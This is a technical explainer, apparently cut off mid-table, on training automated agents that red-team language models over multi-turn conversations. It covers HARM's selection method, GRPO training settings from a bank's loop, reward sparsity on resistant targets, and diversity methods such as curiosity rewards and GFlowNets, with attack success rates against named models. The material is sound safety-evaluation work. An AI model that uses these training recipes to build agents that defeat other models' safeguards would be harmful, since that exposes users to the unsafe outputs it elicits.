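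N limits how far selection can move the agent, a little like the KL penalty's β in reinforcement learning. The program can record only questions that the agent has drawn, so a question's share of the records is at most N times its probability before training. With N at 4, a question that the agent writes once in 10,000 tries makes up at most 4 in 10,000 of the recorded questions at that point in the conversation. The KL divergence between the recorded questions and the agent's own is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16.

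If training reproduces the recorded proportions exactly, making that rare question a thousand times more frequent would take at least five passes with N at 4, because 4⁵ is 1,024. Each pass would need new samples from the updated agent. Zhang and colleagues don't state N or the number of passes, but their description suggests a single pass. If so, selection mostly made the agent use its better questions more often, and could do little to build habits that the imitation agent hardly ever showed.

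Ganguli and colleagues had already applied best-of-N to the target's answers. One type of target in their study generated sixteen answers to every question and showed the crowdworker only the two that a preference model rated least harmful. These targets were the hardest to attack, though they tended to stay harmless by being evasive. This defence needs sixteen answers for every question, whereas HARM uses selection only during training, after which the agent writes a single question per turn.

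### Why selection was cheaper than online reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues chose selection because online reinforcement learning is slow in conversations. Their example is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that keeps generating new text with the current agent throughout training. The turns have to run in order, since the agent can't write its third question before the target has answered the second. A five-turn conversation therefore takes five answers from the target and four questions from the agent, one after another, before the agent can learn from the whole conversation. After a few updates, the agent has changed and needs new conversations.

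Best-of-N also needs a great deal of text, but all of it comes from one unchanging agent, so a developer can generate the conversations in large batches, store them and train afterwards in the ordinary way. Online reinforcement learning over whole conversations was possible, but difficult because of the resources it required. A year later, *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy* (2025) described an attacker trained this way.

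Choosing greedily at each turn limits the number of answers the target has to give. With N = 4 and four turns after the opening, the target gives 16 answers, not counting its reply to the opening. Following up every candidate instead of only the worst would take 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 answers.

### What a greedy choice misses

In the example above, candidate B was a harmless question with a good answer. Suppose that after explaining how galleries check a painting, the target would have explained how to fool them, in an answer scoring −4. Suppose also that the target answers more cautiously after C, so the lowest score available at the next turn is 5. A red team would want to find the conversation through B, but HARM discards B before the next turn, and the agent learns to prefer C.

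What the greedy rule leaves out is the value of a conversation that isn't finished. *Value Probes* (2026) treats red teaming as a decision process in which the state is the conversation so far, h, and the action is the next question, u. In the standard form of such a process, the value of h under the best questioning is:

V(h) = max over u of E[ r(h′) + γ · V(h′) ]

Here h′ is the conversation with the question and the target's answer added, r(h′) is the reward for that answer, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards. HARM's rule is the case where γ is 0.

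If the reward is the negative of the safety score and only one more turn follows, C is worth −1.2 − 5γ and B is worth −6.3 + 4γ, so B is the better question when γ is above about 0.57. At γ = 0.9, B is worth −2.7 and C is worth −5.7.

A developer can measure r after each answer but has to estimate V. *Value Probes* trains an estimator to predict V from the target's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The company that built the target can access these activations, but an outside tester usually can't. Other methods learn from later rewards during training. *MTSA* (2025) uses the rewards of future turns to alternately train an attacker and its target, and *There are Levels to It* estimates value over the whole dialogue with hierarchical reinforcement learning.

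A simpler change to HARM would be for the agent to hold four complete conversations from the same opening, and for the program to keep the one that reached the lowest score at any turn. This also takes 16 answers after the opening, and it would keep B if B led to the worst answer. But the agent would then imitate every question in the chosen conversation, including those that contributed nothing. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this, so how it compares with the greedy rule is unknown.

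### The flipping rate

Zhang and colleagues measure the agent mainly by the flipping rate. Take M conversations of T turns each, and let s_{j,i} be the safety score of the target's answer at turn i of conversation j. For a threshold τ greater than zero, the flipping rate is:

FR(τ) = (1/M) · Σ_j 1[ max over i < T of ( s_{j,i} − s_{j,i+1} ) ≥ τ ]

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise, so a conversation with several large falls counts only once.

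Zhang and colleagues describe this as the share of conversations in which the target's answers go from safe to unsafe. However, the formula checks only the size of the fall and not where it starts or ends. Three invented conversations show the difference, with τ at 6:

| Safety scores over five turns | Flips? | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11, 10, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | Every answer may have been acceptable |
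| 10, 6, 2, −2, −6 | No | The target gave way gradually, by 16 points in all |
| −5, −6, −5, −7, −6 | No | The target was unsafe from the start |

The second conversation is the most worrying omission, because testing over several turns is largely meant to catch gradual erosion. The average safety score at each turn, which Zhang and colleagues also report, would show that erosion.

Zephyr-7B-beta averaged −3.4 on AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 8.5. A fall of six points is therefore large, but smaller than the typical variation in one model's scores from question to question.

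The flipping rate also depends on conversation length. If each of the four steps between five turns had an independent 10% chance of a large fall, 34% of conversations would flip. With nine steps, 61% would flip, even with the same target and agent. Flipping rates are only comparable between tests with the same number of turns and the same threshold.

### Results before and after selection

The test used 2,000 opening questions from the five of the eight categories where the targets differed most in safety. It left out misinformation, environmental and social ethics, and professional advice in fields such as medicine and law. The imitation agent used each question to start a five-turn conversation with each of six open models, for 12,000 conversations in all. The table also gives GPT-3.5's average rating of each model's answers to single questions, converted to a scale of 0–100.

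| Target | Rating on single questions | Average safety score over five turns | Used for selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca | 56.7 | Fell at every turn | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 68.7 | Fell, then rose | No |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 75.5 | Fell, then rose | No |
| Beaver-7B-v1.0 | 77.5 | Fell at every turn | Yes |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.7 | Fell at every turn | Yes |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.9 | Fell at every turn | Yes |

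Single-question tests would have missed these declines. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Mistral and Zephyr behaved differently because they were only partly trained for safety. Both often warned that a request was wrong and then helped anyway. At high thresholds, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Beaver flipped less often than the less carefully trained models.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the selection procedure against the three most resistant targets, Vicuna, Beaver and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned the agent on a mix of the recorded questions and the original human conversations, and called the resulting agent RSFT (rejection sampling fine-tuning). RSFT had a higher flipping rate than the imitation agent on all three targets, with larger gains on those that had flipped least before, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. The paper reports the rates in bar charts but not in the text.

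A developer would want larger gains on resistant targets, since the imitation agent already succeeds against easy ones. But part of the pattern may come from how the gains are measured. When a target rarely flips, more conversations remain that could still flip, and its high scores have more room to fall by six points.

The two agents also differ in more than selection. RSFT was trained on conversations that began with the kind of opening question HARM uses, while the imitation agent had seen only crowdworkers' conversations, so some of RSFT's gain may come from familiarity with the test. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the openings used for selection were separate from the 2,000 in the test, and any overlap could add to that familiarity. A good control would be a third agent fine-tuned on one randomly chosen candidate per turn, because any advantage of RSFT over that agent would have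 to come from using the scores to choose candidates.

GPT-3.5 served as a baseline for both agents, with instructions to red-team the target, stay on topic and persist after a refusal. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-3.5's flipping rate was between those of the imitation agent and the RSFT agent. GPT-3.5 often changed the subject when the target refused. In one published transcript, it moved from a question about terrorism to data encryption and did not return to the original topic.

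A small agent with the right training beat a prompted commercial model, but the evidence is weak. To save money, Zhang and colleagues used only 100 of the 2,000 openings. At a true flipping rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way with 100 conversations, compared with 2 points with 2,000.

### The scorer that trained the agent also tested it

The same scorer supplied the training signal and measured the agent's success rate, as in the experiment of Perez and colleagues. This may inflate RSFT's result, depending on the kind of error the scorer makes.

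Random scoring errors don't carry over to new conversations, so they give RSFT no advantage in the test, but systematic errors inflate the result. For example, if hostile wording in a question lowers the score, RSFT trains the red-team agent to sound hostile, and the test counts the lower scores as flips even if the target's answers are no worse than before.

Human labels for a few hundred of the flips would have shown how many were real, and a scorer not used in training would also have helped. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy* used GPT-4o as a held-out judge and checked its verdicts against human judgments. GPT-3.5 would have been a weaker scorer for HARM because its ratings had helped train the reward model.

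*There are Levels to It* offers some outside evidence because it counts successful attacks rather than falls in HARM's own score. In two tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HARM succeeded 10.2% and 17.5% of the time, while X-Teaming succeeded 50.5% and 41.0% of the time. HARM did better on the newer GPT-5.4-mini, with rates of 24.7% and 20.0% against X-Teaming's 10.0% and 2.0%. HARM's rates are modest, but they suggest that its approach can draw out failures that also count as failures under a different measure. The comparison doesn't separate selection from imitation, so it can't show how much of HARM's success comes from selection.

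### One agent or three

Zhang and colleagues appear to have trained a single agent for Vicuna, Beaver and Llama-2-7B-Chat, although they present the agent as tailored to each target. They pooled the data from selection with the human conversations, obtained "a new version of the red team agent", and used "this agent" against all three targets again. This wording could loosely describe three training runs, but one run is the more natural reading. They published software and data with the conference version of the paper. If these include the training script, it would show whether there was one run or three.

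A single agent isn't necessarily the same for every target, because it reads the target's answers before it writes each follow-up. Leave the human conversations aside, and let π_k be the distribution of the questions recorded against target k. An agent that fits the pooled records perfectly then follows:

π(u|h) = Σ_k P(k|h) · π_k(u|h)

P(k|h) is the probability that a conversation h in the records was with target k. When the targets answer alike, this probability is spread almost evenly across the three, and the agent's questions are an average of what worked on all of them. When one target answers in a recognisable way, P(k|h) is close to 1 for that target, and the agent asks what worked on it. For instance, Llama-2-7B-Chat often calls itself "just an AI" when it refuses, so a single refusal could identify it.

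RSFT could therefore have learned three sets of tactics and chosen between them after the first answer, or simply improved at questioning in general. A higher flipping rate on all three targets fits both explanations. Distinguishing them would require agents trained on one target each, and Zhang and colleagues report none.

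## Training by reinforcement learning

HARM's selection discards most of the scorer's output. If two candidate questions in a turn both draw unsafe answers, the agent trains on only one, and it is never trained to avoid questions that fail. Reinforcement learning uses every score, making each question more or less probable by an amount that depends on its reward. The updated agent then writes the next batch, so a rare question that works can become more common with each round, whereas one pass of selection among N candidates makes it at most N times as common.

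### The policy-gradient update

Researchers in this field call the model in training the policy, hence the symbol π for the agent. Let r(x) be the average reward of question x, which is −s̄(x), and let J be the average reward over all the questions the agent might write. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the gradient of J with respect to the agent's weights is:

∇J = Σ_x r(x) · ∇π(x|z) = E[ r(x) · ∇ log π(x|z) ]

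The first expression is a sum over every possible question, which has too many terms to compute. The second follows from the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π. It is an average over questions that the agent writes, so a program can estimate it from a batch of them. For each question, the program computes the change to the agent's weights that would make the question more probable, multiplies that change by the question's reward, and adds up the results.

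This estimate is noisy. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a failed question with a reward of 0.1 also becomes more probable, and the agent improves only because successful questions gain more. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from every reward:

∇J = E[ (r(x) − b) · ∇ log π(x|z) ]

The average stays the same because the probabilities of all questions add up to one, so the term with b averages to zero. But questions with a reward below b now become less probable. The difference r(x) − b is called the advantage.

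Perez and colleagues used advantage actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a second predictor, the critic, to estimate the reward and uses that estimate as the baseline. PPO normally has a critic too. A critic is one more thing to train, and its early estimates are poor.

### Comparing questions about the same goal

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao and colleagues published in 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning, needs no critic. The agent writes several questions for the same goal, and their average reward is the baseline. In the version that Liu and colleagues use at the Commonwealth Bank, the advantage of question i is:

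A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + 0.1)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose a group of four questions earns 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.29, so the program divides by 0.39.

| Question | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.51 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.26 |
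| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.28 |

The update makes the fourth question more probable and the other three less so.

The added 0.1 matters when all the rewards are close together. If the four questions had earned 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.08, all of them would have failed, but without the 0.1 the best would still get an advantage of 1.72, the same as in the first group. Adding 0.1 lowers that advantage to 0.39.

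Comparing within a group also partly solves the problem that safety scores aren't comparable between questions. If a scorer rates everything about historical massacres two points too low, all the questions for a goal about massacres share that error, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The agent is also given its goals, so it can't drift towards massacres as a subject. Errors that vary between questions for the same goal remain, for example if hostile wording lowers the score.

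### The Commonwealth Bank's training loop

The bank's system has an agent, a target, a scorer and a goal generator, which writes each goal and a criterion for success. The published settings are unusually complete.

| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Agent's starting model | gpt-oss-20b with its refusals largely removed |
| Goals per round | 4 |
| Questions per goal | 12 |
| Rounds | 50 |
| Reward | 1 − c, where c is the compliance score |
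| Successful attack | c below 0.25 |
| Limits on the advantage | −4 and 4 |
| KL weight β | 0.02 |
| Passes over each batch | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The bank chose a modified version because the original tends to refuse requests to write attacks. Training changes only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, which the program merges into the model before the next round.

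The training step lowers this loss:

−(1/B) · Σ_i A_i · (1/n_i) · log π(x_i|z_i) + β · KL

B is the number of questions in the batch and n_i is the number of tokens in question i. Dividing by n_i stops long questions from counting for more than short ones. Full GRPO also contains the ratio of the agent's current probability for a question to its probability when the agent wrote it. This ratio corrects for changes in the agent when a program reuses a batch. The bank uses each batch only once, so it leaves the ratio out.

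Dividing rewards by σ + 0.1 weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, because it increases the differences between rewards but leaves the penalty unchanged. In the example group, a weight of 0.02 has about the same effect as β = 0.008 in the original objective, so making a question a thousand times as frequent adds a penalty equivalent to only 0.05 of reward.

The limit of 4 on advantages never takes effect. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible advantage is 2.44, which occurs when one question in twelve earns 1 and the others earn 0.

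If the target returns nothing or the scorer's output is unreadable, the program first gives the question a compliance score of 1, so that an outage isn't counted as a successful attack. It then excludes the question from training. Otherwise, a broken connection would teach the agent to avoid a question that might have worked, and the false zero would lower the group's mean and make the other questions look better than they were. The program also drops a group if too few questions remain or if the standard deviation of its rewards is below 0.001.

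The training step needs only a batch of computed scores, so the bank can use a different scorer for each kind of failure. A language model judges whether an answer breaks a policy. A fixed rule checks whether the target has repeated part of its hidden instructions. For a detector of personal data, the reward comes from the detector's confidence for each token.

Liu and colleagues report no attack success rates for the loop because their experiments measure the accuracy of scorers. The loop is a good specification to copy, but the paper doesn't show that these settings work better than others.

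### Why resistant targets give no signal

If every question in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. With a yes-or-no reward, this happens whenever all the questions fail or all of them succeed. If each question succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that a group of K questions contains both outcomes is:

1 − (1 − p)^K − p^K

The last column of the table applies this to the bank's 200 groups (four in each of 50 rounds), assuming p stays at its starting value.

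| Success chance p | Groups of 12 with both outcomes | Expected number in 200 groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 11% | 23 |
| 0.05 | 46% | 92 |
| 0.5 | Over 99.9% | 200 |

At p = 0.001, about one run in eleven would end without a single success in 2,400 questions. A developer might conclude that the target is safe, when the agent had never begun to learn. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the same formula and report that training directly against some frontier models of 2026 earned no reward, though those models were not immune to trained agents.

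Larger groups help only a little. At p = 0.001, a goal would need 693 questions for a 50% chance of at least one success. Four such goals would use more questions in one round than the bank's program uses in 50 rounds.

A group without a real success may still contain a false one. Suppose the scorer flags 1% of safe answers as unsafe and misses no unsafe ones. At p = 0.001, about 12% of groups then contain an apparent success, but ten out of eleven apparent successes are scoring errors. These errors also strongly affect training, because a lone success among twelve questions has an advantage of 2.44, compared with 0.83 for each of six successes. On a resistant target, the agent may therefore learn mostly from the scorer's mistakes. The bank's audit found false successes in its records.

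### Graded scores, intermediate rewards and easier goals

A graded score lets the agent learn from questions that only partly succeed. Suppose the target model refuses eleven questions outright, each with a compliance score of 1, and partially answers the twelfth, with a score of 0.7. Under a yes-or-no reward at the bank's threshold of 0.25, all twelve count as failures, so the program drops the group. Under the graded reward, the twelfth question gets a reward of 0.3 and an advantage of 1.50.

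Graded scores can also turn noise into a training signal, because a safety reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score. The 0.1 in the denominator protects against this only if rewards run from 0 to 1, and HARM's scores have a much wider range. If the scores of twelve equally firm refusals had a standard deviation of 0.5, which is small on that scale, their advantages would still be 83% as large as without the 0.1. A developer who uses such a scorer in the bank's program should rescale its scores first.

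Intermediate rewards help when the target has several layers of defence. For example, an input filter may block a question before the target model reads it. If blocked and refused questions receive the same reward, the agent gets no credit for passing the filter. For such targets, the bank's program gives a blocked question no reward and allows a partial reward once the model answers. When all twelve questions pass the filter, this partial reward has no effect, because it is the same for each question and the program subtracts the mean. The agent could also collect it by asking harmless questions, which pass the filter easily, so it has to stay small compared with the reward for achieving the goal. The bank's specialist targets filter answers instead of questions, so the program omits the partial reward for them.

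The bank also gives each goal a specificity between 0 and 1. Goals at 0.67 or above come with detailed guidance, and goals below 0.34 state only a general aim. As the agent succeeds more often, the program makes less specific goals available. This should keep p away from 0 early in training and away from 1 later. Groups are most informative when p is 0.5, according to the formula.

No published test compares the bank's loop with and without any of these remedies. They follow from the arithmetic, but their benefit depends on how often the target gives partial answers, and some targets may give almost none.

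### What reinforcement learning adds

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) directly compares agents before and after training with GRPO. Both versions got the same instructions about strategy and were tested against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests.

| Agent | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after |
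| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one question | 15.8% | 72.5% | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one question | 23.3% | 79.1% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, several turns | 27.5% | 90.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, several turns | 59.1% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 91.0% |

These gains are large, and the smaller model nearly caught up with the larger one. Willingness to write attacks explains only a small part of the gains. Without this training, a version of Qwen2.5-14B with its refusals removed reached 22.5% on AdvBench and 25.5% on HarmBench with single questions.

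*No Offense Taken*, a small replication of the 2022 experiment, seems to contradict this. Its reinforcement-learning agent drew offensive replies 4.15% of the time, while an agent trained only on successful examples drew them 42.05% of the time. However, the two agents started from different material. The researchers trained two lines of agents, one on questions that GPT-2 Large had written unaided and the other on questions it had written with five earlier questions in its prompt.

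| Source of the training questions | Before training | After supervised training | After adding reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No examples in the prompt | 1.67% | 3.71% | 4.15% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 14.7% | 42.05% | 68.91% |

Within each line, reinforcement learning improved on supervised training, by 0.4 points in the first and 27 points in the second. The pattern was the same for two other target chatbots.

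The choice of examples accounts for much of the difference between the lines. The program favoured earlier questions that had worked, so a question that the classifier rated 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to appear in the prompt as one rated 0.1. Supervised training then used only the new questions that succeeded. The second line had therefore gone through two rounds of selection before reinforcement learning began.

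Reinforcement learning probably did so little for the first line because successes were rare. The researchers used PPO rather than a group-based method, but the group formula gives a rough idea of the effect. At a success rate of 3.7%, about 36% of groups of twelve would contain both a success and a failure, compared with almost all groups at a success rate of 42%.

A partial return to the untrained agent's behaviour may also have held the first line back. After reinforcement learning, its questions were more varied, with Self-BLEU falling from 45.0 to 38.8, close to the untrained agent's 37.0. The share of replies on sensitive topics such as drugs and religion was 34.5% before any training, 51.2% after supervised training and 44.7% after reinforcement learning. This may be because the KL penalty pulled the agent back towards plain GPT-2, but the paper doesn't say clearly which model served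 as the reference.

The 68.91% figure has the same weakness as the 42.3% figure from Perez and colleagues. One sexual word appeared in 83% of the lines the agent wrote. Starting from successful examples gave the agent a signal to learn from, but it also made one narrow way of succeeding very common, and reinforcement learning then amplified it.

### Credit across several turns

The simplest form of GRPO gives a whole conversation one reward and applies the same advantage to every question the agent asks. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), calls this approach simple and robust, but slow to credit early steps that mattered. If an agent wastes its second turn on a question about picture frames and succeeds in its fourth, the update also makes the question about picture frames more probable, an error that averages out only over many conversations.

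Comparing questions turn by turn would be more precise, but a fair comparison needs several continuations of the same conversation. With twelve continuations at each of four turns, the target would have to give 22,620 answers. Twelve separate conversations of the same length need 48. *MICA* (2026), a paper on chatbots for emotional support, rejects the turn-by-turn comparison for this reason. It instead combines the immediate reward of each turn with the turn's return, which is the sum of the rewards from that turn onwards, with later ones discounted:

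return_t = r_t + γ · r_{t+1} + γ² · r_{t+2} + …

Unlike HARM's greedy rule, this gives an early harmless question credit for a dangerous answer that follows it.

### A planner and a writer

*There are Levels to It*, first published in August 2025, divides the problem between two trained parts. A planner reads the conversation and the goal and writes a short instruction for the next turn. A writer then turns this instruction into a question without seeing the goal directly. Both are built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with separate adapters, and PPO trains both. (A simpler version of the planner picks from ten fixed templates, most of which assign a persona.)

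The scorer is Llama Guard. Instead of its label, the method uses the probability it assigns to "unsafe", which gives a graded reward between 0 and 1. The planner's reward for one turn is:

P_unsafe(answer) − P_unsafe(question)

The second term favours questions that look harmless. Without it, the agent found unsafe answers, but its questions were no harder to detect. The subtraction may also correct a scoring error. If the guard flags an answer mainly because the question was hostile, both probabilities rise and the difference stays small.

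A critic estimates the planner's future rewards, with a discount γ of 0.99, so an instruction can earn credit for what happens several turns later. The writer drafts several questions, and the program usually sends the one with the highest long-term value predicted by the same critic. This method needs only one answer per turn, whereas HARM needs an answer to every candidate question. However, *MICA* points out that a critic's errors can build up over a long conversation.

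The writer gets a separate reward for individual tokens. Let w be the planner's reward plus a measure of how closely the question follows the instruction. After the target has answered, the program hides parts of the question and calculates w again. The reward for token i is the average fall:

r_i = (1/|M_i|) · Σ_{m in M_i} [ w(question) − w(question without m) ]

For each of the five tokens that receive the most attention from the guard, M_i contains the token alone and its pairs with each of the other four. Suppose w is 0.60 for the full question. Hiding one word lowers it to 0.50, hiding that word with a related word lowers it to 0.20, and hiding it with any of the other three lowers it to 0.50. The average fall is 0.16. Without the pairs it would be 0.10, which leaves out the combined effect of the two related words. In the paper's comparison, the version with pairs did best.

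This reward measures how much a given word affects the guard's assessment of an exchange that has already happened. It takes little compute because the target doesn't answer again. For the same reason, it can't measure whether the target would have answered differently without that word, which is what the writer most needs to know.

The two-part design helped. The table shows the share of HarmBench goals for which an agent got a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct within five turns.

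| Parts trained | Success within five turns |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.1% |
| Writer, with no planner | 31.2% |
| Planner only | 40.7% |
| Writer, with an untrained planner | 47.0% |
| Both | 75.2% |

An untrained planner added 16 points, and training it added another 28. The rate was 75.2% when the target saw only the latest question and 62.5% when it could read the whole conversation, as chatbots normally do. Against the newer GPT-5.4-mini with the whole conversation, the rate was 41.0%, about twice HARM's 20.0%. Training took ten hours on two H100 graphics processors and used about 10,000 questions, four times as many as one of the bank's runs.

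Agents trained with Llama Guard 3 reached 75.2% with the 8-billion-parameter version and 75.1% with the 1-billion-parameter version, while an agent trained with Google's ShieldGemma reached 62.2%. The researchers conclude that better guards train better agents, but the paper doesn't clearly distinguish the guard that supplied the reward from the judge used in the tests. If the judge was also a version of Llama Guard 3, agents trained with either version would have an advantage regardless of the guards' quality. That would also explain why the much smaller version did just as well.

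Two tables give different success rates for the rival method MTSA on the same 30-turn test, 77.0% and 87.0%. The tables also give averages without any measure of spread, although the researchers trained five agents from different random starts. In a published conversation about bullying, the agent writes much of the harmful material itself and the target continues it. Continuing it is still a failure, but a less serious one than supplying harmful advice the user didn't already have.

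## Keeping the questions varied

The 2022 agent that kept asking about being invisible was following its objective. Once an agent finds a question that gets an unsafe answer every time, that objective gives it no reason to look for another.

### Why one question wins

Without a KL penalty, the expected reward is a weighted average over questions:

J = Σ_x π(x|z) · r(x)

J is a probability-weighted average of the questions' rewards, so it is highest when all the probability is on the question with the highest reward. If question A has a reward of 0.90 and question B has a reward of 0.89, moving any probability from B to A raises J.

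If two questions have the same reward, any split of probability between them gives the same expected reward, but training still tends to favor one. In the simplest case, where training adjusts one number per question, the gradient for question x is π(x|z) · (r(x) − J). Two equally good questions with probabilities of 60% and 10% therefore get gradients in a ratio of six to one, which widens the gap between them.

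With the KL penalty, the best agent follows the formula from the first section, written here with the reward r(x) in place of −s̄(x):

π*(x|z) ∝ π_ref(x|z) · exp( r(x) / β )

In an invented example with three questions, A is oddly worded and works very well, B is ordinary and works almost as well, and C is small talk.

| Question | Reward | Starting share | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.02 |
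| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 1% | 2% | 23% | 94% |
| B | 0.8 | 9% | 16% | 76% | 6% |
| C | 0.1 | 90% | 82% | 1% | 0% |

With β at 1, the agent has hardly learned anything. At 0.1, it asks both effective questions, but it asks B more often because the starting model writes B nine times as often as A. At 0.02, the small difference in reward multiplies the odds of A against B by e⁵, about 148, so the agent mostly asks A. Hong and colleagues used a β of 0.001, at which a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

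So the penalty spreads probability over questions whose rewards differ by no more than a few times β, but those questions can all be of the same kind. The formula counts every wording separately, so an agent that cycled through fifty rewordings of A could be exactly optimal. The penalty also gives the agent no reason to try questions it hasn't tried before. A heavier penalty restores variety only by making the agent behave more like the starting model, which is usually a poor red-teamer.

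### Two measured collapses

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), Casper, Lin and colleagues used PPO to train agents built on GPT-2 Large, with and without a reward for variety. The agent had to make GPT-2-xl (1.5 billion parameters) write toxic text in one experiment and make a version of GPT-3 state obvious falsehoods in the other. Classifiers judged the results.

| Experiment | Before training | With the variety reward | Without it |
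| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic text | Under 1% toxic | 31% toxic | 0% toxic, with prompts made almost entirely of "would" and "you" |
| False statements | 30% false | 74% false | 61 of 100 prompts identical |

The 0% is odd because, by the argument above, the agent should have settled on its best question, yet it settled on text that didn't work at all. Perhaps it never found a real success to build on, or it may have found text that misled the classifiers used in training but not the separate one that probably measured the result. Either way, an agent can collapse without having found a weakness, so repetitive output isn't evidence that the repeated question is a good one.

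The variety reward uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. Cosine distance measures how much two embeddings differ in direction, and is 0 when they point the same way. Casper and colleagues rewarded the agent for larger cosine distances between the embeddings of prompts in the same batch.

This helped, but they still saw some collapse. In their published samples from the GPT-3 experiment, all five prompts from one run begin with "Republicans" and all five from the other begin with "Obama". The reward measures variety only within a batch, so an agent could write the same mixed batch in every round without penalty.

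### Rewarding new questions

Hong and colleagues closed that gap by comparing each question with everything the agent had written so far in training. In terms of a safety score, their method, curiosity-driven red teaming, maximises the average of:

−s(x, y) − β · KL − λ_E · log π(x|z) + λ_1 · B_words(x) + λ_2 · B_meaning(x)

B_words is the negative of the question's Self-BLEU against all earlier questions, which measures overlap in wording. B_meaning is the negative of the similarity between the question's embedding and those of earlier questions. Both fall as the agent repeats itself, so the reward for a question that scored well at first keeps shrinking, and no single question stays the best choice.

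The term with λ_E is an entropy bonus, which pays more for questions that had a low probability. On its own it barely helped. A short derivation suggests why. With the entropy bonus and no novelty terms, the optimum is:

π*(x|z) ∝ π_ref(x|z)^(β/(β+λ_E)) · exp( r(x) / (β + λ_E) )

The main settings were 0.001 for β and 0.01 for λ_E, so the reward is divided by their sum, 0.011. The best agent would still ask question A about 7,000 times as often as question B.

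The agent was the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. When the target was a similar model that continued film reviews, the novelty method matched plain reinforcement learning on success and produced much more varied questions. Against two models trained to follow instructions, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, it improved both success and variety, probably because the agent explored more. Making the agent's word choices more random also increased variety, but by much less.

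The success rates cover every question the agent wrote during training, 40,000 or 100,000 per run, so they measure the whole search rather than the finished agent. A developer who uses this method should keep a record of those questions, because the novelty terms keep pushing the agent away from ones that worked.

Hong and colleagues warn that the novelty terms can dominate if their weights are too high, and that the right weights may depend on the model. The risk is greatest with a resistant target. If the target refuses every question, every question earns about the same reward for harm, so the agent can learn only from differences in novelty. It then learns to vary its questions without learning which ones elicit harmful responses.

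### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) seem to have run into this problem in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. They trained an agent with the novelty method against two safety-tuned models, Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat. The agent produced no successful questions against either, and no answer scored above 0.2 for harm on a scale from 0 to 1. In one test on Llama-2-7b-chat, its questions had an average cosine distance of 0.85, which would be an excellent result if variety were the only measure.

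Their alternative is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a model trained to draw each object with a probability proportional to a given reward. For a question x, the reward is:

R(x) = exp( −s̄(x) / β ) · π_ref(x)^(1/γ)

Here s is the negative logarithm of the scorer's probability of harm, and γ controls how much natural wording counts. Because of the logarithm, raising that probability from 0.001 to 0.01 is worth as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, which should help when a target rarely fails. For each question, training lowers this loss:

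( log Z + log π(x) − log R(x) )²

Z is a number that the program learns along with the agent. If the loss is zero for every question, then π(x) = R(x) / Z, so the agent asks each question with a probability proportional to its reward. Suppose R(x) / Z is 23% for question A, as in the β = 0.1 column above, but the agent asks A 94% of the time. The loss for A is then about 2, and reducing the loss makes A less probable, even though A is the most effective question.

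If γ is 1 and both use the same score, this target distribution is the same as the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. The two methods differ in which questions the agent can learn from. A policy-gradient method such as PPO learns from questions that the current agent has just written, so once the agent stops writing B, it gets no further evidence about B. The GFlowNet loss is valid for any question, including those the current agent didn't write. Lee and colleagues therefore mix new questions with old ones from a store, and sample some of the new ones with extra randomness.

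β and γ are hard to set. In one published example, two questions had almost the same harm score, but the starting model rated one as so much less natural that a perfect agent would ask it e⁵⁷ times less often. Both were grammatical. The less natural one was longer, and every extra word lowers a question's probability.

Lee and colleagues therefore add a second stage, which they call smoothing. They keep all the questions from the first stage that pass one threshold for harm and another for natural wording, then train a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them. Every question that passes counts equally, so small differences in reward no longer matter. This stage resembles HARM's fine-tuning on selected questions, except that the questions come from a search designed to keep them varied.

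Most of the success on Gemma-2b-it came from smoothing:

| Method | Success rate on Gemma-2b-it |
| --- | --- |
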